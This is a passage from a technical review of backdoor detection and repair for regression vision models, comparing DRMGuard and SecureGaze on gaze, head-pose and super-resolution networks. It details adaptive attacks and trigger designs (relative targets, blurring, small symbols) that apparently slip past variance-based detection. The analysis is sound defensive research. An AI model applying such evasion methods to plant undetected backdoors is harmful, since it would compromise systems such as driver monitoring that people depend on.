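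The table doesn't show that minimising variance causes the difference in results. Once Neural Cleanse can adjust the target, it also searches for a change that makes the outputs alike, although it measures their spread by absolute instead of squared distances. But it lacks the angle term, the protection of sensitive regions and a generator that can adapt the trigger to each image. Adding these to Neural Cleanse one at a time would show which matters most.

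FeatureRE failed to find any change that gave different images similar outputs. Du and colleagues take this as confirmation that backdoors in regression models don't depend on a few neurons. The failure fits that explanation, but a poorly adapted search could fail for other reasons.

### Repair compared with fine-tuning and pruning

The repair tests used a gaze model backdoored with WaNet. A good repair moves the outputs for triggered images away from the attacker's target and back to the correct gaze. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) deletes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances.

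| Repair | Distance from the attacker's target | Distance from the correct gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31° | 15.90° |
| DRMGuard | 15.36° | 3.29° |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 13.96° | 4.32° |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68° | 16.82° |
| ANP | 4.92° | 13.13° |

Fine-pruning weakened the attacker's control but made the answers slightly less accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well as DRMGuard, so most of the benefit in this test seems to come from further training, with about one degree coming from the recovered trigger. For comparison, a model with no backdoor has an error of 2.35 degrees on clean photographs.

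Fine-tuning had almost no effect on Jiang and colleagues' denoisers, which hardly changed when trained on only about 40 clean photographs. The gaze model had about 4,500. The published repair results omit the error on clean images after repair, which a user would need to know before using the repaired model.

### What happens when parts of the search fail

Removing either the angle term or the protection of sensitive regions made DRMGuard flag all 20 models, both clean and backdoored. Without the angle term, the search kept the changes small but never made the outputs alike, and the detection rule treats a small change as a sign of a backdoor.

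This is a weakness in the rule, which never checks whether the search has succeeded. Requiring the variance of the outputs to fall by, say, 90% before measuring the size of the change would turn many of these alarms into inconclusive results. It would also show whether the angle term is essential or whether V had too little weight. The researchers varied λ₁ only between 10 and 30, which made little difference. Lowering λ₂ from 800 to 600 raised false alarms from one to five out of ten.

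Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds the penalty |1 − R| to the training loss, so that the angles vary as much with the trigger as without it. With a weight of 0.02, the penalty made the backdoor less precise, raising the average distance from the attacker's target from 1.51 to 5.71 degrees. It didn't hide the backdoor from DRMGuard, whose accuracy stayed at 95%.

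### SecureGaze and the white tape

*SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025) defends gaze models with practically the same search, using the same three terms and the same protection of sensitive pixels under a new name. The paper mainly adds more thorough tests, with 20 clean models per dataset and 20 backdoored models for each attack. It also adds a fifth digital attack, which hides an invisible message in each image, and a sixth attack, which uses a physical object as its trigger.

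On MPIIFaceGaze, SecureGaze found all 100 backdoored models but flagged 3 of the 20 clean ones. On GazeCapture, a much larger set of smartphone photographs, it found 99 of 100 and flagged 2 of 20. Its accuracy was 100% on the gaze dataset XGaze and on both head-pose datasets. The tests don't include ColumbiaGaze, where DRMGuard did worst.

The researchers measured the average change for ten clean models on MPIIFaceGaze and set the 3% limit two standard deviations below the mean. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 2% of clean models would fall below the limit, but 15% did in the test on the same dataset. For head pose, the researchers raised the limit to 5%. SecureGaze then found all 20 backdoored models on Pandora, whereas DRMGuard had missed three of ten with the lower limit. A user with a different task would need several clean models of the same kind to set a limit, and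 would then have little reason to use the suspect model.

Du and colleagues compared SecureGaze with seven defences adapted from classification: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, fine-pruning, ANP, ordinary fine-tuning, NAD and RNP. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it as a teacher for the original. RNP looks for suspicious neurons by making the model forget and then relearn clean images. SecureGaze had an AUC of at least 0.967 for every attack in the comparison, while FeatureRE's AUC was between 0.44 and 0.61. In the repair test, the three methods that delete neurons again did poorly.

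SecureGaze seems to have swapped its explanations for missed backdoors and false alarms. It attributes missed backdoors to searches that concentrated on keeping the change small, and false alarms to searches that neglected its size. Under the paper's published rule, however, a small change leads to an alarm and a large one doesn't.

For the physical test, the researchers trained a model on photographs with a digital white square on the face. Four volunteers then sat in front of a webcam with a piece of white tape on their faces and followed a red square around the corners of a 24-inch screen. The attacker's target was straight ahead. This table gives the average distance between the estimated gaze and that target:

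| Volunteer | No tape, before repair | Tape, before repair | Tape, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1° | 1.71° | 15.9° |
| 2 | 18.9° | 1.07° | 16.6° |
| 3 | 11.2° | 0.98° | 10.3° |
| 4 | 9.77° | 1.17° | 7.6° |

The repair removed most of the effect, but the remaining differences of 0.9 to 2.3 degrees could mean the tape still pulls the estimates slightly towards the target. The test covers the repair of only one model, and the paper doesn't report how reliably SecureGaze would identify models with this kind of backdoor.

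A stronger version of the adaptive attack, with the penalty weight raised to 1.0, reduced detection accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, SecureGaze missed about half of the backdoored models. The outputs were then 10.8 degrees from the attacker's target on average, and Du and colleagues consider the attack ineffective. It is ineffective for controlling the estimated gaze direction, but the trigger still put the estimates 12.8 degrees away from the correct gaze, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants a driver-monitoring system to fail.

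### Relative targets keep the outputs different

The search for identical outputs assumes a fixed target. With a relative target, the outputs can remain as different as they were before. For the toy outputs of 20, 100 and 180, the variance changes as follows:

| Attacker's rule | Outputs with the trigger | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20, 100, 180 | 4,267 |
| Always 150 | 150, 150, 150 | 0 |
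| Add 50 | 70, 150, 230 | 4,267 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 30, 150, 270 | 9,600 |
| Multiply by 0.2 | 4, 20, 36 | 171 |

A planted trigger that adds 50 to each output doesn't reduce the variance, so minimizing the variance doesn't lead the search to it. The search would need about as large a change to make the outputs alike as it would in a clean model, and the backdoored model would pass. This applies to Yu and colleagues' attack on image quality scores, which adds a chosen number of points. A trigger that multiplies the outputs by 1.5 increases the variance. A crowd-counting backdoor that reports a fifth of the true number might still be detectable, because it reduces the variance by 96%.

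The closest published test involves scanpath models, which predict the sequence of points a person will look at while searching a picture for an object. Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow My Eyes* that a backdoor that always produces the same path would be easy to detect, so they made the false path depend on the scene. One attack makes the model predict a search for a knife instead of the requested object. The other keeps the correct search but adds stops to make it longer. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the second attack succeeded on up to 93.5% of triggered inputs.

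The knife attack reached 61%, but this figure measures how much less often the model found the requested object, not whether it found the knife.

Romero and colleagues tried five defences, including trigger inversion based on SecureGaze. None removed the backdoors without making the model's ordinary predictions too poor to use, and the defences that preserved those predictions left attack success rates above 40%. This is consistent with the variance argument but doesn't prove it, since scanpaths are sequences of varying length and the defences had to be adapted to them. Running the same defences on a fixed-path backdoor would show how much the varied outputs make the backdoor harder to remove.

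### Applying the search to super-resolution

Guo and colleagues note that defences for super-resolution have received little study, and neither DRMGuard nor SecureGaze was tested on it. The analysis below is based on how the search works and on published figures for the attacks.

A fixed target should be easier to find in super-resolution than in gaze estimation. A clean gaze model can return the same answer for many photographs once the eyes are removed, but a clean super-resolution network reproduces its input. The search would therefore have to make the input images alike to make the outputs alike. If pixel values at a given position have a standard deviation of 57 levels across the images, this would take an average change of about 45 levels. Jiang and colleagues' trigger produces the bug picture by changing pixels by at most 15 levels. The 3% limit might still miss this trigger, because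 it can allow changes of only 6 levels or less.

The angle term may not transfer as well. Some restoration networks compute only a correction and add it to the input image at the end. For such a network to output the same bug for every photograph, the correction has to cancel each photograph, so it must vary between photographs. The features before the last layer would then vary too, even though the final outputs are identical.

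When a backdoor degrades outputs, detection depends on whether the damaged outputs resemble each other. Suppose broad areas of light and dark have a standard deviation of 50 levels across a set of faces, and independent fine detail has one of 15. The total variance is 2,500 + 225 = 2,725. Removing all the fine detail leaves 2,500, a drop of only 8%. A backdoor that blurs faces, like Song and colleagues', would therefore be very hard for the search to detect. Adding different noise to each output would raise the variance. Damage would be as easy to detect as a fixed target only if it made every output nearly the same, such as a plain grey rectangle.

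BadSR is also hard to detect this way. Its altered HR images differ from the originals by about 9 levels at a typical pixel. If the outputs normally have a standard deviation of 57 levels, a change of that size can't reduce the standard deviation below 48, even if it moves every pixel towards the same target, so at least 71% of the variance would remain.

A defender could compare the outputs in feature space instead, because Guo and colleagues design the altered images to have features similar to those of one target picture. The features of triggered outputs might then be more alike than their pixels. But the attacker chooses which network computes those features, and the paper doesn't report how close they get to the target's. The defender would have to guess a suitable network, and the similarity might not carry over to it.

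Small changes are also hard to detect in large outputs. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, and DRMGuard's variance term averages over all of them. If a trigger makes the network draw the same 64 by 64 pixel symbol in every picture, the average falls by only about 0.4%, even if the variance of the affected pixels falls to zero. Computing the variance separately for each 64 by 64 block would reveal the symbol, but the defender would then have 256 blocks to test and more chances of a false alarm. Testing by block would also fail if the change moves with the content, as in BadDepth, which removes a car wherever it appears.

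For relative targets, a defender could look at the change in the output instead of the output itself. In the toy example, adding 50 changes every output by the same amount, so the changes have no variance. But a clean super-resolution network also responds consistently to many input changes. For example, if a small square is added to the input, the network enlarges it. The defender would therefore have to search for a small input change whose effect on the output is both consistent and unexpectedly large. Universal perturbations can have such effects on clean networks too, so the defender would need to know how strongly comparable clean networks react before treating the result as evidence of a backdoor.
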